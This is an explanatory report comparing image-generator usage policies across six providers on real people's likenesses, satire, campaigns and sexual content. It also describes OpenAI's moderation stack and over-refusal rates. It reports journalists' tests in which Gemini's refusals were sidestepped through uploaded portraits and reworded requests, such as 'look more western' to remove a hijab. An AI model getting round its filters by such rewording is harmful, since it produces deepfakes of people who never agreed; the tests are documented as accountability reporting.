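# The principles behind image-generation usage policies at major AI providers

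## How image generators are governed, and what would count as a principle

An AI image generator produces a picture from a written request, and most current ones can also alter a photograph the user uploads. The companies that run them publish rules on what people may make, covering subjects such as real people, nudity, gore, extremist symbols and other people's cartoon characters. They also use filters to block some requests. The rules differ considerably between companies. They may still rest on a few shared principles, such as not harming the person in the picture, or they may mostly reflect what each company's lawyers and advertisers will accept.

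### Where the rules are

A usage policy is the published set of rules on what users may not do with a service. Some companies call it an "acceptable use policy" or "prohibited use policy". *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) counts 127 distinct prohibitions across 30 such policies from AI developers. Developers make these policies contractually binding through their terms of service or through a licence that comes with the model, and a user who breaks the rules can lose their account.

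Six providers' policies cover most of the range. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) apply to everything the company sells and hardly mention images, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is just as general. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which governs the Grok system built by xAI, covers pictures of real people in much more detail. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* resemble the house rules of an online club and include a reminder to have fun. Adobe's *Generative AI User Guidelines* (2026) have a section on other people's copyrights and trademarks, and Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also applies to people who run the company's models on their own machines.

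| Provider | Date of the text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | current |
| SpaceXSI | 14 August 2026 | current |
| Adobe | 15 May 2026 | current |
| Stability AI | 31 July 2025 | in force in January 2026 |
| Google | 17 December 2024 | unchanged in August 2026 |
| Midjourney | undated | wording of June 2026 |

OpenAI's policy text is only weeks old, but its rules on images of adults predate it. The company's summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), covers model training, minors, high-stakes decisions, national security and resellers, but not likeness (a recognisable depiction of a particular real person).

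A usage policy binds users, but what the system will draw depends on the provider's model policy, its internal rules about permitted images. Klyman notes that model policies are generally broader than usage policies. Outsiders know them mostly from system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its risks, safeguards and test results. OpenAI's system cards include at least two rules that do not appear in its usage policy. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published with the successor to the company's DALL·E generators, disclosed that the system would refuse to imitate the style of a living artist. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists religious figures and religious satire in a footnote, among the subjects that the filters should guard against.

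Google publishes a layer in between, the *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which list outputs the app should avoid and go further than the usage policy. The usage policy bars users from generating content that "facilitates" violence, which a gory battle scene for a horror novel presumably doesn't. But under the guidelines, Gemini should also avoid sensational or gratuitous violence "whether real or fictional", so it may well decline the scene.

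Other rules are even more scattered. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the websites of 14 AI tools and found moderation rules on 44 separate pages. Only five tools had a usage policy on its own page, and nine kept some rules in the help section. One company can also have several sets of rules. Adobe, for example, has separate guidelines for Experience Cloud, its line of marketing products.

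### One request, step by step

In practice, users encounter the safety stack, a series of checks on the request, any uploaded images and the finished image. OpenAI has described its stack in more detail than most providers. A user might, for example, upload a photograph of a colleague and ask ChatGPT to show him in handcuffs between two police officers.

Before the request reaches the image model, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policy and can refuse it. (In the April 2026 version, classifiers, which are programs trained to sort inputs into categories, did this job, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).) If the request passes, another AI model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies and the intent behind a prompt, monitors the input. This monitor checks the wording and the uploaded photograph, and the stack also analyses the two together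 for malicious edits. The combined analysis matters for the handcuffs request because a snapshot of a colleague and a picture of an arrest are each harmless alone, and only the combination suggests a smear. If the monitor flags the input, the process stops before an image is generated.

Otherwise the image model makes the picture and the monitor checks it before the user sees anything. This last check is needed because a prompt doesn't reliably predict the resulting image. Midjourney warns users that innocent prompts occasionally produce indecent images. OpenAI also applies a separate biological-risk policy to every input and output, and it marks the images it releases with origin metadata and an invisible watermark.

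It is hard to tell from outside whether the handcuffs picture would get through. A prompt can also end in a harmless picture, rather than refusal or compliance, as more than three quarters of the deliberately provocative prompts did in OpenAI's September 2026 tests.

Enforcement continues after an image is generated. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes human review of flagged content, warnings, account limits and a right of appeal, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes much the same process. In *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, Grimm (2026) compared his own experiences of being moderated on Twitter, Pinterest and OpenAI's DALL·E 2, and found that users of all three faced the threat of suspension.

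A stack can let through an image that the model policy bars, or it can refuse a request that the provider's own rules allow, which is called over-refusal. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. In 2025, OpenAI found that letting the chat model refuse requests as well reduced violations but increased over-refusals. A single refusal is therefore poor evidence of a rule, since the filter may have made a mistake. A single success is also poor evidence that the rules allow a request, and Midjourney tells users that an input that passes its automatic block is not necessarily allowed.

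### Models that anyone can download

All of these checks run on the provider's computers, between the user and the image model. Users can bypass them with an open-weight model, whose files they can download and run without the developer's filters. Among image generators, the best-known example is Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. When someone runs it at home, the company receives no request to check and can't withhold the finished image.

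Only the licence remains. Stability AI says its policy covers "self-hosting", and anyone who uses the files agrees to it. The penalty it names is loss of access to Stability's products and services, which can't matter much to someone who already has the model on a hard drive. Suing is also difficult because, as Klyman points out, these are copyright licences, and it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). He still expects companies to comply because their legal departments dislike risk, and most private users don't want to make prohibited content anyway.

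A developer can also put some limits on what the model itself can produce, for instance by removing explicit pictures from the training data. But users can train the model further on their own pictures, and they share the resulting variants. Among the websites that host these variants, Hugging Face bars content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, and Civitai bars showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context". *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) nonetheless documents many variants tuned to reproduce particular real people, many tagged with terms such as "nsfw" or "porn".

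### Six candidate explanations

Why do the lines fall where they do? There are at least six candidate answers, and they overlap.

Under the depicted-person principle, a company should refuse to make an image when making it would wrong or harm the real person shown. SpaceXSI's ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons" is an example, because the person in the photograph is the victim even if nobody believes the image is real.

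Real-world uplift is the extra ability to do harm that someone gains from an image. The danger here is what a viewer can learn from the picture. Before the April 2026 release, OpenAI showed a bioweapons expert some infographics its model had made, and the expert judged a few of them accurate enough to help a novice with harmful tasks.

Under the deception principle, a company should refuse to generate an image that viewers are likely to mistake for a record of a real event. For example, a photorealistic image of an explosion at a real airport could cause people to evacuate the terminal, even if it wrongs no identifiable person and doesn't show how to build a bomb.

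Under the offence principle, a provider refuses to generate an image because viewers would find it shocking or degrading, whether or not it harms anyone. Midjourney asks users to avoid pictures of "people in showers, on toilets", a rule that is hard to explain on any other moral ground when the people are invented. By its own account, OpenAI has been moving away from this principle. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by its head of model behaviour, describes a shift from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm.

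The property principle applies when an image uses a character, work or style that belongs to someone else. The clearest example is Adobe's warning against prompts "designed to generate copyrighted, trademarked, or otherwise infringing content."

The last candidate, legal and commercial exposure, is not a moral principle. On this account, companies draw the lines where lawsuits, regulators, app stores or advertisers would hurt them. For instance, OpenAI promises in its *Service terms* (2026), with exceptions, to cover business customers against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property. This gives it a financial reason to refuse to generate a film studio's characters, whatever it thinks of the studio's rights.

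Klyman offers some evidence for this explanation. Of his 30 policies, 26 explicitly prohibit misinformation and only 21 explicitly prohibit harm to children or child sexual abuse material. He takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or liability. He may be right, but the count is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 30 policies also ban illegal content in general. Child sexual abuse material is illegal nearly everywhere, so a policy can leave it out without permitting it. Misinformation is often legal, so a company that wants to ban it has to do so explicitly.

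### Minors

All six providers ban sexual images of children, including children who do not exist, and this ban works differently from their other rules. OpenAI prohibits child sexual abuse material "whether or not any portion is AI generated", and Midjourney's ban explicitly covers generated images as well as real ones. Google bars content that "facilitates" non-consensual intimate imagery (nude or sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent), but it bars anything that "relates to" child sexual abuse, which covers much more.

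Enforcement is harsher too. OpenAI reports every instance of child sexual abuse material, including requests for it, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and bans the account at once. In 2025 it tuned the classifier that sorts people in uploaded photographs into adults and children to treat doubtful cases as children, accepting that it would misjudge some young-looking adults. At that launch, the company did not allow even innocent edits to realistic photographs of children.

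The depicted-person principle cannot explain all of this by itself, because an invented child is not a real person whom the image wrongs. Either offence or legal exposure could explain it. It makes more sense to treat the protection of minors as a constraint that every provider applies before weighing anything else. Since all providers share this constraint, it does little to show which of the six explanations is right.

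OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, including on self-harm and extremist content, so the same request can get a different answer depending on who asks.

### What it takes for a principle to explain a policy

A principle explains a policy if it predicts what the policy allows and prohibits, including in cases the drafters did not have in mind, and if the company follows it even when doing so is against its interests.

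A principle must predict decisions because it is easy to fit one to a known rule. Every provider refuses to make a fake photograph of a real politician naked, but this reveals little about their principles because there are several possible reasons. The image wrongs the politician, might fool people, would disgust many of them and could get the company sued. Cases where the possible principles predict different decisions are more useful. The depicted-person principle would rule out a sexual cartoon of a named actress, but the deception principle would not, since nobody would mistake it for a photograph. Only offence and perhaps commercial exposure count against a gory painting of invented soldiers. Requests that nobody had in mind when writing the rule are better still. If the drafter was thinking of living celebrities, for example, the rule may not cover someone who died a century ago, so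 the company's decision in that case helps show which principle it follows.

Legal and commercial exposure can seem to explain almost any policy, because someone can always name a bad headline that the policy avoided. This explanation should get credit only where the relevant law, lawsuit or app-store rule can be named in advance, and preferably where the policy changed when the outside pressure did.

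A company that refuses requests can lose customers to a laxer competitor, while one that allows them can be blamed for what its users make. But a prohibition is weak evidence of what a company believes if the company gives up nothing by adopting it. Klyman found that developers of open-weight models listed more prohibitions on average than developers of closed ones, 24.5 against 20. Klyman suggests that one reason is that a developer gives up little by adding a ban it cannot enforce. By his count, Stability AI had 44 prohibitions and OpenAI had 46, but OpenAI has to turn away paying customers to keep to its list, while Stability AI does not have to turn away anyone who has downloaded its model.

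## Published rules on depicting real people

Every provider restricts pictures of real people, but the restrictions differ. OpenAI's main rule depends on whether viewers could mistake the image for a real one. SpaceXSI's rules cover the kinds of injury that people sue over, and Midjourney also bars pictures that are merely inflammatory. The differences matter most for politicians, because users often have good reason to depict or mock them, but a convincing fake can mislead voters.

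### The likeness clauses

OpenAI prohibits using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The clause applies only when both conditions hold. It doesn't cover a picture that fools viewers if the person depicted consented, though OpenAI's separate ban on deceit might. It also doesn't cover a picture that nobody could mistake for a photograph, even if the person objects. Intent doesn't matter, so a user can break the rule without meaning to fool anyone.

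The clause combines the depicted-person principle with the deception principle, and it bars less than either would alone. OpenAI lists it under privacy, next to a ban on building facial recognition databases without consent, so the company seems concerned about the person depicted as well as the audience.

OpenAI's model policy may be stricter. Its September 2026 system card lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" as something its filters should guard against. Read literally, this covers any generated picture of a real person doing something they never did, including cartoons that the usage policy allows. OpenAI probably doesn't mean that, but it gives no threshold for realism.

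SpaceXSI bans "deceptively impersonating a real person" and depicting people in a defamatory manner or in a false light. In American law, defamation is a false claim that damages someone's reputation, and false light is a misleading portrayal that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, whether or not it damages the subject's reputation. SpaceXSI classes these acts, along with nudification, as violations of privacy and of the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and face. Consent does not appear in the list, so SpaceXSI seems to allow a realistic picture of an actress walking her dog, which OpenAI's clause bars unless she agreed.

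The two companies also differ on flattering fakes. Suppose a photorealistic picture shows a prime minister carrying a child out of floodwater, but the rescue never happened. OpenAI's clause bars the picture without the prime minister's consent. SpaceXSI's likeness rules probably allow it, because it isn't defamatory and a flattering portrayal is rarely offensive enough to count as false light. A user who passed it off as a photograph would break a separate SpaceXSI rule against misleading others about the use of AI. SpaceXSI's list fits the depicted-person principle, but it fits the aim of limiting legal exposure about equally well, because American courts award damages for the wrongs on it.

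Google prohibits impersonating someone "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", so whether an image breaks the rule depends on the user's intentions. A magazine can publish a realistic fake under an honest caption, but someone who presents the same image as news breaks the rule. Google can't see the caption or the intention when it generates the image, and the label may not stay attached. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025), an audit for the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, found that users could easily crop out the visible watermark on Gemini's images. An invisible watermark remains, but ordinary viewers may have no tool that detects it. Most popular chatbots also failed to identify AI-generated images, even their own, when the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested them in 2026, according to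 *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

Google's published guidelines for the Gemini app contain no rule on likeness or public figures. However, Google runs a complaints process for adults who believe that someone used its tools to generate or alter their likeness without their "explicit consent". The complainant uploads the image and takes a selfie to prove their identity. If Google upholds the complaint, it may restrict the account of the user who made the image, but complainants can't use the process to get the image taken down. Google says only that such images "may violate" its usage policy, so it is unclear whether a lack of consent alone is a violation.

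Adobe bars impersonation and the spread of deceptive content "that could lead to real-world harm". It also lists publicity rights alongside copyright and trademark as third-party rights, in effect applying the property principle to a person's likeness. Midjourney bars imagery of real people "that could be used to harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm". Because this rule depends on how someone might use the image, it could cover almost any unflattering picture.

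### Typing a name and uploading a photograph

In 2025, OpenAI had different rules for making images of real people from uploaded photographs and from text prompts. Its user guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), barred users from editing images of any real individual "without their explicit consent". Users could generate images of public figures from a text prompt without consent, but public figures who objected could fill in a form.

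This opt-out replaced OpenAI's attempt to stop its older DALL·E generators from producing any image of a public figure. When OpenAI dropped that approach in March 2025, it cited the value of educational, historical, satirical and political speech. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the staff did not want to judge who was "important enough" to count as a public figure, so they let anyone the model could depict opt out.

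There is a reasonable case for treating uploads more strictly. A model given only a name can draw only people whose faces it learned in training, who are mostly famous. An uploaded photograph lets it depict anybody, including a classmate or an ex-partner. A consent rule for uploads therefore protects private people without requiring a list of celebrities. For celebrities, though, the use of an upload is not a very good indicator of harm. Under the 2025 guidance, a user needed no permission to make a cartoon of a president from a typed name, but did need it to turn the official portrait into the same cartoon.

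An opt-out is also weak protection, because public figures have to know about the form and submit it. It has little to do with deception, since a fake photograph of a senator misleads voters just as much if the senator hasn't opted out.

OpenAI's service terms of 13 November 2026 still bar users from reproducing anyone's likeness from an uploaded image "without express consent and all necessary rights". The rule applies whether or not the result is realistic, so a user who wants to see a colleague in handcuffs needs the colleague's express consent, even for a comic strip. Strictly speaking, someone turning a holiday photo of friends into a watercolour needs their consent too. Yet OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promotes the new model as better at preserving the subjects of users' reference photos, and reports that the company's image products generate more than 3 billion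 images a week. OpenAI can't check consent at anything like that scale, so in practice the rule mostly makes the user responsible for getting permission, as the legal-exposure explanation would predict.

It is less clear whether the opt-out is still in effect. OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, the index of its rules, doesn't list the 2025 guidance, and neither of the 2026 system cards mentions an opt-out. Either way, the likeness clause in the usage policy also covers text prompts. A politician doesn't consent to a realistic fake just by not opting out, at least in the ordinary sense of consent.

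OpenAI reversed the default for its video app, which it closed in April 2026. According to *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), the app tried to block public figures unless they had opted in by registering their likeness, and users who uploaded photographs of other people had to attest that those people agreed. OpenAI told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that the rules differed because hyperrealistic video and audio raise concerns about "likeness, misuse, and deception" (*Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*, 2025). By that reasoning, the rules for still images should tighten as the images become more realistic. OpenAI acknowledges in both 2026 system cards that its newer models could make more convincing deepfakes, and it has added safeguards, but neither card describes an opt-in for stills.

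With Google's Gemini, uploading a photo was at first an easier way to get an image of a real person than typing a request. Digital Camera World's *Google's AI refuses to generate deepfakes… unless you give it a photo* describes a test soon after Gemini gained new photo-editing tools in 2025. Gemini refused a typed request for a picture of Donald Trump. When the tester uploaded Trump's official portrait and asked Gemini to reimagine the person, it quickly produced a recognisable image of him. The next day it refused the same wording, but it still complied with a request for "someone who looks similar to this person".

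That asymmetry had ended by October 2025, when the Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia's journalism school, asked six generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. Gemini, until recently one of the strictest, drew realistic images of Trump, Joe Biden and Taylor Swift, among others. ChatGPT drew about half of the fifteen, and Meta AI refused only Swift. ChatGPT may have refused some requests because the person had opted out, but an outsider can't tell those refusals from filter errors. A few weeks later, Chomnalez and Rubinson tested Gemini with nine prompts that involved public figures. It produced pictures of them every time, and Chomnalez and Rubinson found no published Google policy against it.

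More recently, Gemini has shown some signs of the opposite asymmetry. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) describes how *Guardian* reporters uploaded a picture of a woman and asked Gemini to remove her headscarf. It refused, saying that it couldn't alter the appearance of real people without their consent, but when they asked it to make her look more "western", it produced a picture of her without the hijab. The woman was AI-generated, so there was nobody to give consent. Gemini's explanation resembles OpenAI's upload rule, but a chatbot's account of its own rules is poor evidence of what the company decided, and neither Google's usage policy nor its Gemini guidelines contain a general ban on editing photographs without consent.

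Google gives developers more direct control. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes a setting for its older Imagen models that allows "adults only, including celebrities", and a newer technical reference from Google lists a separate setting for prominent people. At least for these customers, Google seems to treat pictures of celebrities as a product option and to give the celebrities no say.

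### Satire, the dead and children

None of these companies' usage policies explicitly exempts satire. OpenAI's likeness clause still leaves room for it, because a caricature doesn't confuse anyone about authenticity. An obvious joke is usually safe under SpaceXSI's rules too, because defamation and false light both depend on what viewers believe to be true. Google may make exceptions for artistic work, but it also prohibits content that facilitates "the insulting of others", which, taken literally, would rule out many political cartoons.

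Midjourney's rules leave much less room for satire. The rule that bars racist and homophobic content also bars "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures". In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted AI videos that portrayed Vice President JD Vance as a cartoonish oaf. The videos would hardly have deceived anyone, but many of Vance's supporters presumably found them inflammatory, and a similar still image would probably break Midjourney's rule. The offence principle partly explains this rule, because Midjourney describes itself as an open-by-default community, where members see one another's pictures and might reasonably want to be spared some of them. But Midjourney applies the same rules to images made in private or later deleted. The reason there can't be to spare other members, though it might be to protect the company's reputation.

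Consent rules are hard to apply to the dead, who cannot give consent. OpenAI's clause bars every realistic image of a historical figure if "someone" includes the dead, and none if it means only living people. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) mentions complaints from the families of Martin Luther King Jr. and others. Amid these complaints, OpenAI acknowledged a free-speech interest in depicting historical figures in Sora but let their estates object.

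Google's rule covers real people "living or dead". Under it, a teacher can generate a labelled picture of Woodrow Wilson, who died in 1924, using a laptop, but a user can't pass off a fake archive photograph of him as real. Both results follow from the deception principle, because a forged historical photograph misleads people alive today whether or not it wrongs Wilson. SpaceXSI's legal categories give him little protection, because American law doesn't recognize defamation of the dead and the right of publicity outlives a person only in some states.

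The companies' rules on ordinary likenesses of children vary more than their rules on sexual images of children. In 2025, OpenAI tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors, even from a text prompt. Google lets business customers choose whether Imagen can depict people of all ages or only adults, and the default for the Imagen 4 generation models is all ages. Google's likeness complaints process is closed to anyone under 18, so a minor whose classmates have altered a photograph of them has to use the general reporting tools. OpenAI's likeness clause doesn't specify who can consent on a child's behalf.

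### Campaign images

OpenAI prohibits using its products for political campaigning, lobbying, or election interference. Midjourney bars images "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election". Google bars only deliberately misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes. Adobe and SpaceXSI have no campaign rule.

The OpenAI and Midjourney bans depend on what an image is for. Both companies prohibit a candidate from generating a stylised drawing of herself for a campaign poster, even if the slogan is true and the drawing neither wrongs nor deceives anyone. Andrew Cuomo's first advertisement for New York's 2025 general election was similar. It showed him operating a subway train and washing windows at a great height. Cuomo had obviously agreed to appear, and CJR describes the scenes as immediately recognisable as AI. If his campaign made stills of those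 scenes with either company's tools, it would break the current rules.

OpenAI places its ban alongside rules against manipulating and deceiving people. The company may be worried about mass persuasion, which a rule about individual pictures would miss. A simpler explanation is commercial risk, since a company that helps produce one party's posters is likely to annoy the other. This is a guess, since no law requires these companies to refuse honest campaign posters.

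A filter can't easily enforce a rule about purpose, because a campaign poster and a classroom exercise may be the same picture. Midjourney took a cruder approach before the 2024 presidential election, blocking all requests for images of Biden and Trump. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) reports on AI attack ads as a trend in the 2026 midterms. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found that OpenAI's new generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Ahmed and Doyle's *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center reran its spring tests on six generators in October and saw real safety improvements at only one company. Both tests used false claims, which the rules against deception would also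 cover, so they don't show whether anyone enforces the ban on honest campaign material.

### One handshake under five policies

Suppose a user types a request for a photorealistic picture of a serving prime minister shaking hands with a convicted fraudster. The two have never met, and neither has agreed to appear. The user then asks for the same scene as a newspaper cartoon, and isn't working for a campaign. The published rules point to these answers:

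| Provider | Photorealistic picture | Cartoon | Principle that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Deception, with an exception for consent |
| SpaceXSI | No | Usually | Depicted person, or legal exposure |
| Google | Yes, unless the user means to deceive | Yes, unless it counts as an insult | Deception |
| Adobe | Yes, unless spreading it could cause real-world harm | Yes | Deception |
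| Midjourney | No | Probably not | Offence, or commercial exposure |

The deception principle predicts both of OpenAI's answers. But if the user starts from a press photograph of the prime minister, the service terms require express consent for the cartoon too, and the principle can't explain that requirement.

For SpaceXSI, the realistic version is close to a textbook case of false light, because it invents a compromising association. The cartoon would normally count as comment. But however crudely it was drawn, it could defame the prime minister if readers took it as an allegation that the two really were in business together.

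Google's and Adobe's rules focus mostly on how a picture is used. A novelist could put the realistic picture on a book cover, clearly labelled as fiction, and probably break neither company's rules on deception, although the prime minister might still complain to Adobe about publicity rights. The cartoon deceives nobody, but Midjourney would presumably consider it "inflammatory" because it links a national leader to a fraudster.

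In early 2026, NewsGuard asked three image generators for pictures of five political leaders with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender who died in 2019. According to The Star's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds', study says* (2026), Grok produced all five, ChatGPT produced none, and Gemini refused only the one of Trump, a distinction that is hard to derive from any rule Google has published. The current SpaceXSI policy dates from August, after the Grok pictures were made, so they don't test it. ChatGPT's refusals are consistent with OpenAI's likeness clause, but it gave a different reason, that it can't show real people in "scenarios that imply sexual abuse", so it might have agreed to show a political leader with a fraudster.

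The answers change again if the handshake really happened, say at a private dinner with no photographer, and a newspaper wants a realistic reconstruction. The picture no longer misrepresents the prime minister, so SpaceXSI's bans on defamation and false light barely apply. Google allows it with an honest caption. Even the deception principle gives little reason to refuse. OpenAI's clause still bars it without consent if readers could mistake it for a photograph, so the prime minister could stop the newspaper from using ChatGPT to illustrate a true story by refusing consent.

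## Published rules on sexual content

A ban on "sexual content" can cover sexual images of minors, of real adults who have not agreed to them, or of adults who do not exist. All six providers ban sexual images of minors and, in some form, non-consensual sexual images of real adults. Google, Midjourney, Adobe and Stability AI also bar at least some sexual images of invented adults, while the usage policies of OpenAI and SpaceXSI contain no general ban on them.

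| Provider | Real adults who have not consented | Invented adults |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bars "non-consensual intimate content" | No general ban in the usage policy, but a stricter model policy |
| SpaceXSI | Bars nudification and pornographic likenesses | No general ban |
| Google | Bars content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery | Bars content made for pornography or "sexual gratification" |
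| Stability AI | Bars non-consensual intimate imagery | Bars sexual acts but does not name nudity |
| Adobe | No specific clause, but general bans on explicit nudity and privacy violations | Bars pornographic material and explicit nudity |
| Midjourney | Bars all sexualised images | Bars all sexualised images and nudity |

### Telling adults from minors

The bans on sexual images of minors differ slightly in scope. OpenAI and SpaceXSI bar "sexualizing" children, and Stability AI bars even "suggestive depictions". Adobe bars all nude depictions of minors, which, read literally, would include non-sexual art such as the cherubs on a baroque ceiling. Enforcement is still developing. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting abuse material and resources for developers.

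Age is a harder problem than wording. An invented person has no actual age, so the system has to estimate one from the face, the body and the words of the prompt. A provider that blocks all sexual images can mostly avoid making this estimate, but one that allows sexual images of adults has to get it right every time.

Virginia raised this issue when it sued SpaceXSI and several related companies on 23 November 2026. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), the state alleges that Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model, told it to "assume good intent" and said that terms such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply a minor. The guidance on terms settles doubtful cases in favour of making the image, although it is accurate in that a nineteen-year-old is a teenager. OpenAI, by contrast, tuned its 2025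 classifier to treat doubtful faces as children.

### Undressing real people

SpaceXSI has the most detailed nudification clause. Its August 2026 policy bars users from undressing real people in pictures and from altering a real person's image or likeness to show them "in an intimate or sexual context". The second ban also covers pictures without nudity, such as one that puts a colleague in lingerie on a hotel bed. Another line bars pornographic likenesses, including those made by typing a celebrity's name instead of altering a photograph. The policy also bans websites that sell prohibited outputs.

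OpenAI, Google and Stability AI use the broader terms "non-consensual intimate content" or "imagery" without defining them. These terms clearly cover a fake nude, but they may not cover the lingerie picture, depending on how much clothing an "intimate" image can include. None of these policies makes clear whether removing a woman's headscarf, as *Guardian* reporters asked chatbots to do, counts as undressing her.

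Adobe's May 2026 guidelines don't mention non-consensual images. Their ban on explicit nudity covers a fake nude whether or not the person agreed, but Adobe would have to rely on its general rules about harming others and violating their privacy to act against a fake picture of someone in lingerie. Midjourney bars sexualised imagery of anyone. In its rules for the Editor, a tool for altering pictures, it threatens offenders with suspension or a ban without a refund, and promises "especially strict action" over sexualised images of real people.

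Providers' rules differ on sexual images of a person who consents to them. If an adult performer uploads her own photograph and asks for a nude version to promote her work, Adobe's and Midjourney's rules prohibit it, and Google's probably do as well, because the result would be pornography. OpenAI's usage policy doesn't prohibit it. SpaceXSI's clause doesn't mention consent, but it appears in a list of ways to violate someone's privacy or right of publicity, and the performer can hardly violate her own. Rankin reports that the company responded to the lawsuits by condemning "explicit images of real people made without their consent", which supports this reading.

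Deception matters less in these rules than in the rules on ordinary likenesses. OpenAI's likeness clause exempts a cartoon that nobody could mistake for a photograph, but its ban on non-consensual intimate content has no such exemption. Google allows impersonation if the user discloses it, but disclosure does not excuse a fake nude. SpaceXSI bars pornographic likenesses whether or not anyone believes they are real. A sexual cartoon of a named actress therefore appears to break all three companies' rules, as the depicted-person principle predicts.

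### Invented adults

The four companies that restrict sexual images of invented adults set different limits. Google's usage policy restricts sexual content mainly by purpose. Its example is "content created for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification", so the same nude might be acceptable in a life-drawing manual and prohibited as erotica. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app also cover what the picture shows, and say the app should avoid graphic sexual acts and sexual body parts shown "in an explicit manner".

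Midjourney bans certain subjects regardless of purpose, including nudity, fetishes and people in showers. Adobe bars "pornographic material or explicit nudity", which presumably leaves some room for discreet nudes. Since 31 July 2025, Stability AI has barred content relating to sexual intercourse or sexual acts, but its policy doesn't mention nudity.

These differences have some odd results. An art student who asks for an image of a nude model standing in a studio breaks Midjourney's rules but apparently not Stability AI's. A teacher who asks for a line diagram of intercourse for a sex-education class breaks Stability AI's rules if "relating to" is read literally, although few people would call the diagram pornographic.

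### OpenAI's shelved adult mode

OpenAI's usage policy allows an adult to ask for an erotic picture of an invented couple, as long as it contains no sexual violence. The policy prohibits "exposing minors to age-inappropriate content", including sexual content. This rule would be largely redundant if the company barred sexual content for everyone.

The model policy is stricter. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it aimed to prevent attempts to generate "erotic or sexually exploitative imagery". It treated real people as a separate and more serious case, with additional safeguards against sexual deepfakes. Sexual content was still a blocked category in OpenAI's September 2026 tests of Images 2.5. The checks on its main model blocked 89.1% of the provocative sexual prompts but only 16.3% of the violent ones, and most of the violent prompts ended in a harmless picture. OpenAI doesn't separate prompts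 about real people from prompts about invented ones, so these figures don't show how strictly it treats invented adults. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer system card, for Images 2.6.

Someone who asks for the erotic couple breaks no published rule on sexual content, but the system will probably refuse. Rewording the request to get past the filter does break a rule, because the usage policy bans "circumventing our safeguards". The title of a complaint on OpenAI's own forum, *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, fairly summarizes this mismatch.

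OpenAI's system also refuses some requests that the company means to allow. In its 2025 tests on erotic content, the full system's over-refusal rate was about 12% on prompts from human testers and 14% on machine-generated ones. OpenAI gives no examples of the permitted requests, so outsiders can't tell whether they included classical nudes or only couples kissing.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would relax its rules for text by letting ChatGPT offer erotica to verified adults. He defended the decision by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). After two delays, OpenAI shelved this "adult mode" indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web attributes that decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors (*OpenAI shelves erotic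 ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026).

OpenAI's explanations were milder. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), the company wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was refocusing on other products. The mode still had no launch date in early September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted that users who asked for erotic content ran into the existing restrictions.

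Adult mode would probably not have changed the rules for pictures. Parameter, another news site, reports that the plan covered only text and kept the limits on explicit images, audio and video. Altman's "moral police" argument doesn't explain this difference, since it seems to apply as much to a drawing of an invented couple as to a story about them. OpenAI may have had a separate reason for treating pictures differently, such as the risk that users would make explicit images of real people.

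### Grok's spicy mode

The company behind Grok took the opposite approach and sold adult content as a feature. *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Feature lets you Generate Sexually Explicit Images* (Adarsh, 2025) describes a paid option in Grok's video generator that produced sexually explicit material. There seems to be a market for such content. In June 2026, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cited a report that "not safe for work" uses made up "well over half" of traffic.

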